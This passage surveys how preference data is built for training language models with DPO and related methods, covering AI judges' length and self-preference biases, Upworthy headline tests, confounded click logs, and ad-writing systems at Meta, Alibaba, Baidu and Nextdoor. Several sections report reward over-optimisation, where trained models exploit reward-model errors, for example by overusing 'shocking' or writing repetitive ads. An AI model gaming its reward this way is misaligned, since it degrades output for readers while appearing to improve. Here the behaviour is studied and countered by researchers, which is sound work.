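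The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, since longer answers are often more complete and even a fair judge might favour them somewhat. *Judging the Judges* (2026) checked whether each verdict favoured the longer answer and found that most of its five judges preferred length, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers. All five usually chose a complete answer over a truncated one, so at least some of their preference for length was justified. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), all four judges except Skywork had a length bias. Developers therefore need to measure length bias in the judge they plan to use.

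Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because the judge's answers may be better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked only at cases where the judge's answer was worse. They replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge favours both poor answers equally, it is probably just bad at judging that question.

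Some judges do favor their own answers, but less than earlier work suggested. About half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues retested lost statistical significance. On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being better, but only 6.8 percentage points remained after subtracting its preference for other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained.

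Hiding the author's name does little to stop a judge from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%. The judges may instead be responding to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they tend to cite.

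### Where AI judges do poorly

Some comparisons require expertise and have no checkable answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

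Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels on an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Fable 5, agreed on 60% and the worst on 41%, while random guessing would give 50%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agentic work.

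Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that removing the prompt improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. DPO pairs almost always contain two answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt results are more relevant, though 18 pairs are too few to establish much.

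Human labels were also unreliable before discussion, when researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for labels that researchers gave with strong confidence after discussion. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, but in others the researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and better tools.

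A low score on TASTE does not mean that models have poor research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each of eight research problems. In that test, the model could run experiments and learn from the results, whereas a judge comparing two proposals gets no such feedback.

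Expert labels also cost much more than $1.30. Collecting the scores for TASTE took about 90 researcher-hours, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final benchmark. If TASTE's labels are correct and all errors are random, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that it takes about seven labels from a judge with 60% accuracy to match one from a judge with 77%. Seven AI labels would still cost far less than an hour of a researcher's time. But extra labels would not help if the judge consistently prefers the wrong proposal, as Fable 5 may have done on the same-prompt pairs.

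## Headline tests: predicted preferences against actual clicks

Headline tests record readers' clicks rather than their stated preferences. Researchers have used the Upworthy archive, a collection of A/B tests from a news website, to check predictions about readers and to train models on the clicks.

### The archive and its fault

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered 150,817 versions, which received 538 million impressions (an impression is one showing to one reader) and 8.2 million clicks. Versions could differ in headline, image or both, and readers saw the article only after clicking. The average version had about 3,600 impressions and 54 clicks, a click rate of 1.5%.

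That is a small number of clicks for choosing a winner. At these averages, two headlines have to differ by almost 0.6 percentage points, such as 1.5% against 2.1%, to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), a set of slides on training models with this archive, gives the example of two headlines about the death penalty. One got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and the other got 26 from 2,974, a click rate 38% higher. Two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much in about one test in four, but a preference pair made from this test would still mark the second headline as chosen.

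The archive also has a known randomisation fault. When every version has the same chance of appearing, the versions should receive nearly equal numbers of impressions. If two headlines share 7,000 impressions, a split of 3,300 to 3,700 is almost five standard deviations from even, which suggests that the headlines were not assigned at random. The Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive* reports systematic randomisation problems in 22% of tests. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* dates the problems to between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, and concludes that tests from that period "were not fully randomized". Engineers contacted by the Upworthy Research Archive (2024) could not identify a code change that would explain the fault. The archive's maintainers worked with the researchers behind six published studies and found no material effect on the studies' results, but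 they advise against using tests from those months to confirm a hypothesis.

### Asking a model and training it on clicks

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, left out the faulty months and used the rest to compare two ways of predicting clicks: asking a language model which of two headlines would do better, and training a model on the recorded clicks. Both headlines in a pair led to the same article and had the same image and lead paragraph, so only their wording differed. The training data came from tests before October 2014, and later tests supplied 2,892 pairs for the comparison.

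| Method | Correct on 2,892 pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompt only | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with ten similar solved pairs in the prompt | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompt only | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier on sentence embeddings, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Both Qwen3-8B results come from the same pretrained model, and training it on clicks raised its score by almost 33 points. Model size mattered much less, since a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat every prompted model. Using more computation with the prompted models helped only a little. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus 5.5 scored 70.2% with a single quick answer and 73.7% with longer reasoning and a majority vote over five answers.

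Qwen3-8B was asked which headline it would click, while Opus was asked which headline had the higher click rate at Upworthy. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the second question, at 57.0%. The 86.5% result came from training the model on the headlines from a test together and fitting its answers to each headline's share of the click rates, which is not DPO. Training on only the winner and loser of each pair, which is closer to the data used in DPO, gave 85.5%.

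From each test, Jung and An took the pair of headlines with the most statistically significant gap in click rate, and they dropped the third of tests that had no significant gap. When choosing from all the headlines in a test, the trained 8B model picked the best one 46.1% of the time, against 25.1% for random guessing. Near-ties make this task harder, and chance often decides which of two similar headlines gets more clicks. Even among the selected pairs, Opus was right on 77.5% of the third with the widest gaps but only 67.3% of the third with the narrowest. A DPO dataset built from all of Upworthy's tests would contain many more near-ties.

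Jung and An surveyed no readers, so their results concern only models' opinions. Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which was catchier. The respondents did not do significantly better than random guessing. GPT-4 had the harder task of finding the best headline in a whole test, and it did only a little better than guessing, with 38 to 40% correct against 33%. Giving GPT-4 worked examples with wrong answers instead of right ones made no significant difference.

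Ye and colleagues point out that these failures don't mean the headlines are equally good. Sites run experiments because staff can't reliably predict the winner. But the failures are a problem for constructed pairs. If a developer asked a model for a less catchy version of a headline and marked it as rejected, the label would depend on the same kind of prediction that did so badly in these tests.

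### A cue with the wrong sign

In one of Jung and An's test pairs, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a click rate of 0.27%. Opus and the untrained Qwen3-8B picked the second headline, and the trained Qwen3-8B picked the first. Jung and An looked for a short pair in which the models split this way and only the losing headline had a question mark, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.

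The full set of pairs gives better evidence. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one, with a correlation of −0.174 between having a question mark and winning. In the untrained Qwen3-8B's choices, the correlation was +0.075, so the model tended to favour question marks even though they went with fewer clicks. Random errors could not have reversed the sign. If a developer used the untrained model to label headline pairs for DPO, training would push towards headlines with question marks. After Qwen3-8B was trained, its correlation was −0.176, almost the same as for readers.

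Perhaps a question headline looks as if it should make people curious. The data show which features the models favoured, but not why readers clicked.

The evidence that Opus is biased about question marks is weaker and depends on the standard of comparison. The correlation between question marks and Opus's choices was −0.072, less than half the true effect, but a judge with the same accuracy and purely random errors would have a correlation of about −0.077. Jung and An did find a significant shortfall when they compared Opus with a click-trained classifier whose answers they had corrupted until it was equally accurate.

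Training on clicks did not correct Qwen3-8B's excessive preference for longer headlines. Longer headlines did win somewhat more often in the click data (a correlation of 0.118), but the trained model's predictions correlated more strongly with length (0.160), as did those of the untrained version (0.151) and Opus (0.171).

### Behaviour that the text does not explain

When Jung and An repeated the comparison on other kinds of behaviour, training helped less consistently. One task, using data from Microsoft News, was to identify which of up to five headlines a particular reader had clicked. On 3,000 new cases, Sonnet 5.5 was right 38.6% of the time when its prompt listed headlines the reader had clicked before. An 8B model trained on the site's clicks and given the same history was right 38.1% of the time. Training on other readers' clicks therefore gave no measurable advantage over a prompt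 that included the reader's own history. In an earlier sample, adding that history had improved each model's score by about nine points.

Watch time was even harder to predict. Each pair contained two videos that the Chinese app Kuaishou had shown to the same user on the same day. The user had watched only one of them to the end or for more than about 18 seconds, and the trained model picked that one 56.2% of the time from the captions alone. On a subset of 1,000 pairs, it scored 55.9% and Sonnet scored 53.5%, which was not a significant difference. Captions probably contain little information about how long someone will watch, so DPO pairs made from watch time would teach a caption-writing model very little, even if the app had measured watch time perfectly.

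Training did help the model predict likes on short videos. Given titles and written descriptions of four frames, the trained model correctly sorted 78% of 200 new videos into highly liked and little liked, compared with 58% for Sonnet. The platform's recommendation system determined which videos people saw, so the likes partly reflect that selection.

### Ads inside chatbot answers

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested prompted judges on where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They made four versions of each answer in 258 conversations, with the same ad in a different position each time, and had people compare the versions two at a time. For each pair, people answered six questions by choosing one version or a tie. The questions included which version they preferred overall and which ad they would click if they had to click one.

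Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human answer 44 to 50% of the time. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions, the models' answers were inconsistent in 31% of cases on average, and in 24% for the most stable model. DPO on the human comparisons raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 40.3% to 50.5% for ads with a "Sponsored" label and from 36.5% to 55.8% for ads without one. It then beat all eight prompted models, though only by 2.4 points on labelled ads.

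The prompted judges also erred in a consistent direction. People preferred unlabelled ads late in the answer and labelled ads after it, but seven of the eight judges ranked placement after the answer first for both.

The human answers in this study are stated preferences, because nobody clicked a real ad. The wording of the question changed which ad position won. For unlabelled ads, people preferred the late position overall but said they would be more likely to click an ad at the end. A developer who trained a model on the click answers would therefore place ads differently from one who trained it on the overall preferences.

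### What DPO learns from winning headlines

Since opinions predict clicks so poorly, an alternative is to train on the clicks themselves, as companies have also done with ad tests, but this can produce bad headlines even when the labels are correct. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) presents a method to prevent this. *From What Works to Why It Works*, an abstract of this research, reports that standard fine-tuning on the Upworthy tests raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also increased hyperbole and narrowed the model's vocabulary. "Standard fine-tuning" probably means DPO, since the abstract discusses DPO's β and Sudhir's slides report that "vanilla DPO" made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common.

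Even a small real effect on clicks could produce a change of this size. Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds of the word by about 110. With β at 0.1, the DPO optimum reaches that factor if headlines with the word win 61.5% of their comparisons against headlines without it. If the word raised the click rate from 1.5% to 1.6% and the two headlines were otherwise equally good, the headline with the word would win about 63% of tests with 3,600 impressions per headline. The study may have used another β, and real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures show only that the word didn't have to be very popular with readers.

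A preference pair records which headline won but not by how much. The winning Batman headline had more than four times its rival's click rate, while the winning death-penalty headline's lead could easily be due to chance. Both pairs would enter the DPO dataset as one chosen and one rejected headline, with equal weight at the start of training.

The tests also cover a narrow range. Upworthy's editors presumably used "shocking" now and then, for stories that suited it. No test compared a site that used the word occasionally with one that used it in almost half its headlines. Readers of the second site might learn to ignore the word or stop visiting. As in the bold-heading experiment, the pairs showed which change was preferred but not how far to take it.

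A headline test can also correctly identify which version attracts more readers without showing that that version serves them better, just as users may approve of a product change that harms them.

Changing tastes seem to be a smaller problem, at least over two years. Jung and An trained a simple classifier only on tests from before late June 2013 and applied it to pairs from 2015. Its accuracy was 3.3 points lower than with the full training data. Training on an equally small sample of recent tests lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and the remaining 1.4 points could be due to chance.

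### Adding tested explanations

As a remedy, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou give the model reasons why headlines won. A reasoning model reads small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes why the winners did better. It might suggest that they open a curiosity gap, centre on a protagonist or include details that matter to the audience. The method then checks whether adding each hypothesis improves the generated headlines across the whole training set, and uses a search to pick the best combination. The selected hypotheses become part of the model's input during fine-tuning.

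According to the abstract, β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and the hypotheses limit the direction. This makes sense as a way to avoid over-extension, because without an explanation, the easiest thing for a model to learn from a successful headline may be one of its words. A hypothesis such as "It opens a curiosity gap" covers many differently worded headlines, so the model can become more likely to write all of them without repeating any one word. But a hypothesis can pass the check by improving the output even if it isn't the true reason readers clicked.

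Human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time; the rest were presumably ties. Without those, the split was about 55% to 45%. The difference is statistically significant, but the phrase "wins handily" in Sudhir's slides seems generous. The abstract's other results may matter more. The method reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary without targeting any of them, and its advantage was greatest when there were few tests to learn from. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve all the measures at once, perhaps because a model can replace one overused phrase with another.

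The evaluators' votes are stated preferences, so they don't establish that the new headlines would attract more clicks. This is awkward because the project started from the premise that A/B tests contain information that opinions lack. But asking people may be the better test if the aim is to avoid headlines that readers click and then dislike.

### Why random assignment matters

Many companies have years of click logs but few experiments, so the logs are an obvious source of preference pairs. Pairs made this way can be confounded, meaning that some outside factor affects both who reads a text and how they respond. Suppose a site has equal numbers of regular and occasional readers, and regular readers click more on everything. Its recommendation system gives 80% of headline A's impressions to regular readers and 80% of headline B's to occasional readers.

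| Headline | Regular readers' click rate | Occasional readers' click rate | Rate in the log | Rate with random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| B | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.25% |

B does better with both groups, but A has the higher overall click rate in the log. A preference pair based on the log would mark the wrong headline as chosen, and more impressions would not fix the error. Random assignment prevents this by giving both headlines the same mix of readers, which is why the fault in Upworthy's system mattered.

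Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, state the difference formally. Let Y(x) be the response a person would have to text x, whether or not they read it. A developer wants the average of Y(x) over the population, but a log gives only the average among people who read x. The two averages are equal if which text people read is independent of how they would respond, and random assignment guarantees this. In the paper's example, people who tend to read hate speech are also more likely to rate it highly.

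*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) showed that DPO can amplify a confounded signal. On the question-and-answer site Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays had higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions showed the same pattern, and scores rose and fell with the number of views, so traffic was a more likely cause than better writing. After the voting was over, Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, so the greeting can't have affected the scores. Loghmani then built pairs in which the higher-scoring answer was the chosen one. The model used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning, close to the one in seven expected from copying the data, and in 21.2% after DPO.

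Loghmani also used Upworthy's tests to measure how much worse a model predicts winning headlines when it learns without experiments. One model learned from pairs of headlines tested against each other, and another from a simulated log that kept one random headline from each test, along with its click rate. On new pairs, the first model reached an AUC of 0.82 and the second 0.74. AUC measures how well a model's scores separate winners from losers, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The second model did better than guessing, so the log contained useful information. Some of the gap between the models may also come from the amount of data, since the log had only about 26% as many headlines.

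Click rates at Upworthy rose and fell from month to month, and Loghmani's models partly learned this pattern instead of what made a headline good. A company with only logs may find this problem hard to notice. Validation data from the same log had the same monthly pattern, so settings that let the model keep more of the pattern scored better. The settings that worked best on real A/B pairs constrained the model almost three times as strongly as those chosen on the log data.

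Corrections are possible when the developer can measure the confounder. Loghmani's method estimates its effect on the outcome and subtracts it before training, which worked well in simulations where the confounder was known. Lin and colleagues start from randomised data and estimate the average response to a model's texts as

$$\frac{w_1 Y_1 + w_2 Y_2 + \dots + w_n Y_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

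Here n is the number of people, xᵢ is the text that person i received and Yᵢ is their response. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the model writes the text, π_θ, divided by the probability that the experiment assigned it, q. If the model is twice as likely to write a text as the experiment was to assign it, each response to that text counts double. The estimate uses the size of each response, which a DPO pair does not. Lin and colleagues also describe a version that adds predictions from a second model, which can be trained on ordinary logs. Errors in those predictions do not bias the result as long as the assignment probabilities are correct.

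The weights also show that an experiment provides little information about a model whose headlines differ greatly from those tested. If "shocking" appeared in 0.7% of the tested headlines and 43.7% of the model's, headlines with the word would have an average weight of about 62, and the estimate would depend heavily on a very small part of the data. The formula also assumes that a reader's response to one headline doesn't depend on the others in circulation. Upworthy's tests measured responses to individual headlines on a site where most of the other headlines stayed the same. To measure the effect of using "shocking" in nearly half of all headlines, a site would have to randomly assign readers to whole feeds, some written by the new model and some by the old one.

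## Facebook ads: training on the results of real ad tests

Meta has far more click data than Upworthy had, and has used some of it to train AdLlama, a model that writes ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the model and reports a large randomised trial of it. AdLlama works inside a tool called Text Generation, which suggests variations on the ad text an advertiser enters. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and one ad can run with up to five versions of its text.

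### The instructions behind the earlier model

Meta released the tool in November 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its training data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which rewrote existing ads following instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize", "pose as a question" and "focus selling point". The smaller model then learned to imitate the rewrites through supervised fine-tuning. A second version was also trained on rewrites by human contractors who followed similar instructions. Jiang and colleagues found the synthetic rewrites more creative but more likely to contain made-up facts, while the contractors' rewrites were often better but less varied.

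This training treats a rewrite as better than the original because of the instruction that produced it, much as a constructed pair does. The instructions reflect a designer's theory of what makes a good ad, and the data doesn't test that theory. For example, the instruction "Pose as a question" looks doubtful because headlines with question marks tended to lose in Upworthy's tests, though ads may be different.

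### Pairs of ads that differ only in their text

Before Text Generation existed, some advertisers wrote several texts for the same ad. The image, title and targeting settings stayed the same, and Facebook recorded each text's click-through rate. Jiang and colleagues took human-written English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each. They formed about 7 million pairs and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred.

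Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs. They then created AdLlama by using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the second imitation model to write ads with higher scores. They also tried a reward model that predicted the click rate of one text at a time, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

AdLlama did not use DPO, but most of the important points about its labels also apply to DPO. Its reward model fits the same kind of label with the same kind of loss, so wrong labels teach the wrong preferences under either method. The main difference is that PPO uses the reward model to score new ads that the model writes during training, while DPO learns only from the two texts in each pair. A separate reward model also lets developers add other terms to the score, such as a length penalty.

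### What 57% accuracy means

The reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of the pairs kept out of its training data, where guessing would give 50%. This is far below the 86.5% that Jung and An's model reached on Upworthy headlines. But Jung and An tested only pairs with a statistically significant gap, while Jiang and colleagues describe no such filter.

Many of the labels must be wrong by chance. Suppose that users would click on one text 2.7% of the time and on another 3.0% of the time. With 2,000 impressions each, the expected numbers of clicks are 54 and 60, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 10.5. The probability that the better text has the higher observed rate is roughly

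$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.030 - 0.027}{\sqrt{(0.030 \times 0.970 + 0.027 \times 0.973)/2000}}\right) = \Phi(0.57) \approx 0.72$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, and the result counts half of all ties as correct. About 28% of such labels would be wrong, even though the better text is 11% better. The minimum was 2,000 impressions, and many texts probably had more:

| Impressions for each text | Better text has the higher rate | Reward gap that fits the labels |
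|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 72% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 6.1 |

In the last column, the fitted reward gap grows with the number of impressions, even though each text's true click rate is the same in every row. This happens because a label records only which text won. The scores therefore partly reflect how often Facebook showed an ad. DPO would have the same problem, and the larger gap would change the model more.

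Label noise also limits the score any model can get on the held-out pairs. If every pair were like the one in the first row, a perfect judge of ads would score only 72%. On such pairs, a reward model that scored 57% would be picking the truly better text about 66% of the time, assuming its errors were unrelated to the errors in the labels. If half of the pairs had no real difference and the rest were like the first row, a perfect judge would score only 61%. The true mix of gaps is unknown, so a score of 57% is weak evidence of how well the model judges ads.

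A weak signal can still be useful when there are millions of pairs. Suppose that in 1% of pairs, a phrase appears in only one of the two texts, and the text with the phrase wins 51% of the time. With 7 million pairs, there are 70,000 such comparisons and the standard error is about 0.19 percentage points, so 51% is more than five standard errors above 50%. With 700 comparisons, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the effect could not be distinguished from chance. A reward model can combine many such small clues. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that training with 28% of labels randomly flipped takes about five times as many pairs, so 7 million noisy pairs would be as useful as roughly 1.4 million clean ones.

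The reward model also doesn't have to be right about any particular ad. If it chooses between the 2.7% and 3.0% texts and is right 66% of the time, the average click rate is 2.90%, a relative gain of 1.7% over the 2.85% from choosing at random. PPO can gain more by shifting the language model towards whole classes of text that tend to score well.

### Whether both texts reached the same people

A large dataset makes consistent biases just as easy to learn as real effects, so it matters who saw each text. Facebook probably didn't show the texts to random samples of users. Jiang and colleagues say that the feature that supplied the data "automatically tests and optimizes" to find the most engaging version. MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*, a news report on the feature's launch, likewise describes a system that serves whichever combination is predicted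 to do best, and distinguishes the feature from Facebook's A/B testing tool. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in click rates directly to the text because everything else about the ad was the same, but the users who saw each text may also have differed.

Two ads with identical targeting settings can still reach different audiences. The settings determine who can see an ad, and an auction determines who does, based partly on predictions of how each user will respond. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who compares an ad about attractive gardens with one about saving water. The platform might show the second ad mainly to people who comment on nature posts. If those people are already more interested in the landscaper's services, the water-saving ad could get more clicks even if its text is less persuasive. Braun and Schwartz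 call this "divergent delivery" and show that it can distort the size of a measured difference or reverse its sign.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that such imbalances are common. The team, which included Meta employees, used 86 characteristics to compare the users who saw each version in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. The groups' averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of comparisons. A quarter of the differences were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. When both versions had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding settings, the share of differences above 0.2 standard deviations fell to 14.4% for ads meant to produce sales or similar actions, and to 5.1% for ads meant only to raise awareness.

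Those figures come from Meta's A/B testing tool, which first assigns users to versions at random and then lets the delivery system choose among the users in each group. If the feature that produced AdLlama's pairs doesn't randomly assign users first, its audiences may be even less balanced. A moderate imbalance would be enough to change many labels. If keen users click on 4% of ads and other users on 2%, raising the keen users' share of an ad's audience from 50% to 65% would add 0.3 percentage points to its click rate, equal to the difference between the two texts in the noise example.

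Burtch and colleagues point out that divergent delivery is intentional and often useful to advertisers, who want to know how an ad will perform when the platform chooses its audience. This is a fair point for an advertiser choosing between two finished ads, but it is weaker for a reward model. The model's only input is the text, so it may score an ad's wording too highly when the clicks came from an audience that was more likely to click anyway.

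### Length, repetition and the choice of checkpoint

During PPO training, the model tended to write longer and longer ads, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The reward model had presumably learned to score longer ads higher, but it isn't clear whether users preferred longer ads or whether length was correlated with something else that attracted clicks.

A second problem was that, after a certain number of training steps, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive even though the reward kept rising. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model instead of improving at the task. The spread of "shocking" in headlines generated after training on Upworthy's tests is a similar problem.

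The researchers dealt with this problem by stopping training early, using two checks to pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). The first was a second reward model trained on a different part of the data. It can detect when the ads exploit quirks of the first reward model, but both models learned from the same kind of click data and could share any bias towards length or particular audiences. The second was a small set of human preference labels, so stated preferences helped decide when to stop training AdLlama, although the training signal came from clicks. The paper doesn't give the number of labels or their results.

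Later systems check quality during training as well. *Interactor* (2026), for example, credits an ad for quality only if an AI judge finds that the ad meets every rule in a list. It also updates its click model daily.

### The ten-week trial

The trial ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 the second imitation model. Jiang and colleagues counted clicks on the new ads each advertiser created to prompt an immediate action, such as a purchase or a sign-up, whether or not the advertiser had used the tool's suggestions. Because the assignment was random, any bias in AdLlama's training labels does not invalidate this comparison.

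After adjustment for advertisers' earlier click rates and other characteristics, click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%, p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so there is reasonable evidence of an improvement but considerable uncertainty about its size. Without the adjustment, the rate was 13% higher with AdLlama (3.44% compared with 3.04%).

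Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 compared with 16.8), though not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra variations also make the result for clicks harder to interpret, because Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best. Having more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

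The two models in the trial also differed in both training data and training method. AdLlama learned from millions of click comparisons through reinforcement learning, while the imitation model learned from curated rewrites through supervised fine-tuning. Simpler training on the same click data might have achieved much of the gain. The trial didn't test a model trained on AI-labelled pairs either, so it can't show how much better real clicks are than an AI judge's predictions.

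### DPO on clicks for shopping titles

A study at the Chinese company Alibaba separates the method from the data more clearly, and it used DPO. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, had a language model write five alternative titles for each of 200,000 shopping items. The site showed these and the original human-written title with equal probability for two weeks. Each training pair combined a new title that had beaten the original with the original itself. The trained models then wrote titles for other items, which the site tested against the human-written ones:

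| Training | Items where the new title had the higher click rate | Overall change in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on each item's best new title | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| DPO | 56.0% | +3.5% |
| DPO, weighted by reliability | 58.5% | +3.8% |
| DPO, weighted by reliability and size of gain | 60.2% | +4.8% |

DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on data from the same experiment, so the training method seems to matter. To measure reliability, Chen and colleagues ran a second, identical experiment alongside the first. A pair kept its full weight if the new title won in both and got half the weight otherwise. If each experiment picks the better title 72% of the time, as in the noise example, both pick the same title about 60% of the time, and a title that wins both is truly better 87% of the time. The second weight depends on the winner's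 margin, which plain DPO ignores.

Noise was a serious problem here too. Titles from an earlier DPO run on 50,000 pairs beat the human-written ones on only 42.1% of items. Chen and colleagues then trained separate models on pairs from items with up to 100, 101 to 500, and more than 500 page views. On held-out pairs with many views, these models were right 52.3%, 54.9% and 57.6% of the time, respectively.

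In addition, a model wrote every chosen title and a person wrote every rejected one, so authorship alone predicted the label. DPO may therefore have taught the model being trained, in part, to avoid the keyword-heavy style of the human titles. That style might well put shoppers off, but pairs in which the human title won would have shown when the style was worth keeping.

### Clicks and sales

Advertisers usually want sales more than clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used click-through rate as a proxy for conversion rate, which they found too noisy because purchases and other conversions are rare. If 5% of clicks led to a purchase, an ad with 2,000 impressions and a 3% click rate would produce about three purchases, far too few to rank two texts. An ad that promises too much could also attract clicks from people who then don't buy.

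Training on sales can still lead to over-optimisation. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad-writing system at the Chinese company Baidu that rewards a high predicted conversion rate, the predicted share of impressions that lead to a conversion. Adding this reward to basic checks on length and format raised the predicted conversion rate from 0.13% to 0.45%, but lowered the score for relevance, accuracy and compliance from 0.88 to 0.66 and the score for variety from 0.48 to 0.21. The complete system, which also rewards quality and variety, scored well on both but had a predicted conversion rate of only 0.20%. In a live test, its actual conversion rate was 9.2% higher than that of an older production model.

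### Nextdoor's email subject lines

An earlier project used click data to filter a model's writing instead of retraining the model. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, sends users emails that each contain one post, and had always used the post's opening words as the subject line. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested subject lines written by ChatGPT. For a post about a local petition, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which was more informative than the original subject line but had only 56% of its click rate.

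ChatGPT's subject lines also reduced sessions, or visits to Nextdoor, by 6.5%. Telling ChatGPT to copy an interesting phrase from the post limited the drop to 2.8%. Zeng and colleagues then trained a small reward model on earlier A/B tests to choose between ChatGPT's phrase and the post's opening words. Using the model's choices raised sessions by 1% compared with always using the opening words.

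The reward model picked the subject line with more clicks 66.85% of the time. An off-the-shelf GPT-3.5 model, when asked which line was more engaging, was right 42.5% of the time. But the line made from the opening words had won in about 60% of the training examples, so always choosing it would probably have scored about 60%. Judging by the reported error rates, the reward model chose ChatGPT's line only about 22% of the time. Much of the improvement over unfiltered ChatGPT therefore came from rejecting its suggestions.

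Nextdoor's labels were less exposed to divergent delivery than Facebook's, because the company divided each post's recipients into two groups and sent each group one of the lines. The labels were still noisy, even though Zeng and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than 300 sends and pairs whose click rates differed by less than 10%. If each line went to 300 people and 5% clicked, the click rates of two equally good lines would differ by more than 10% by chance nearly 80% of the time.

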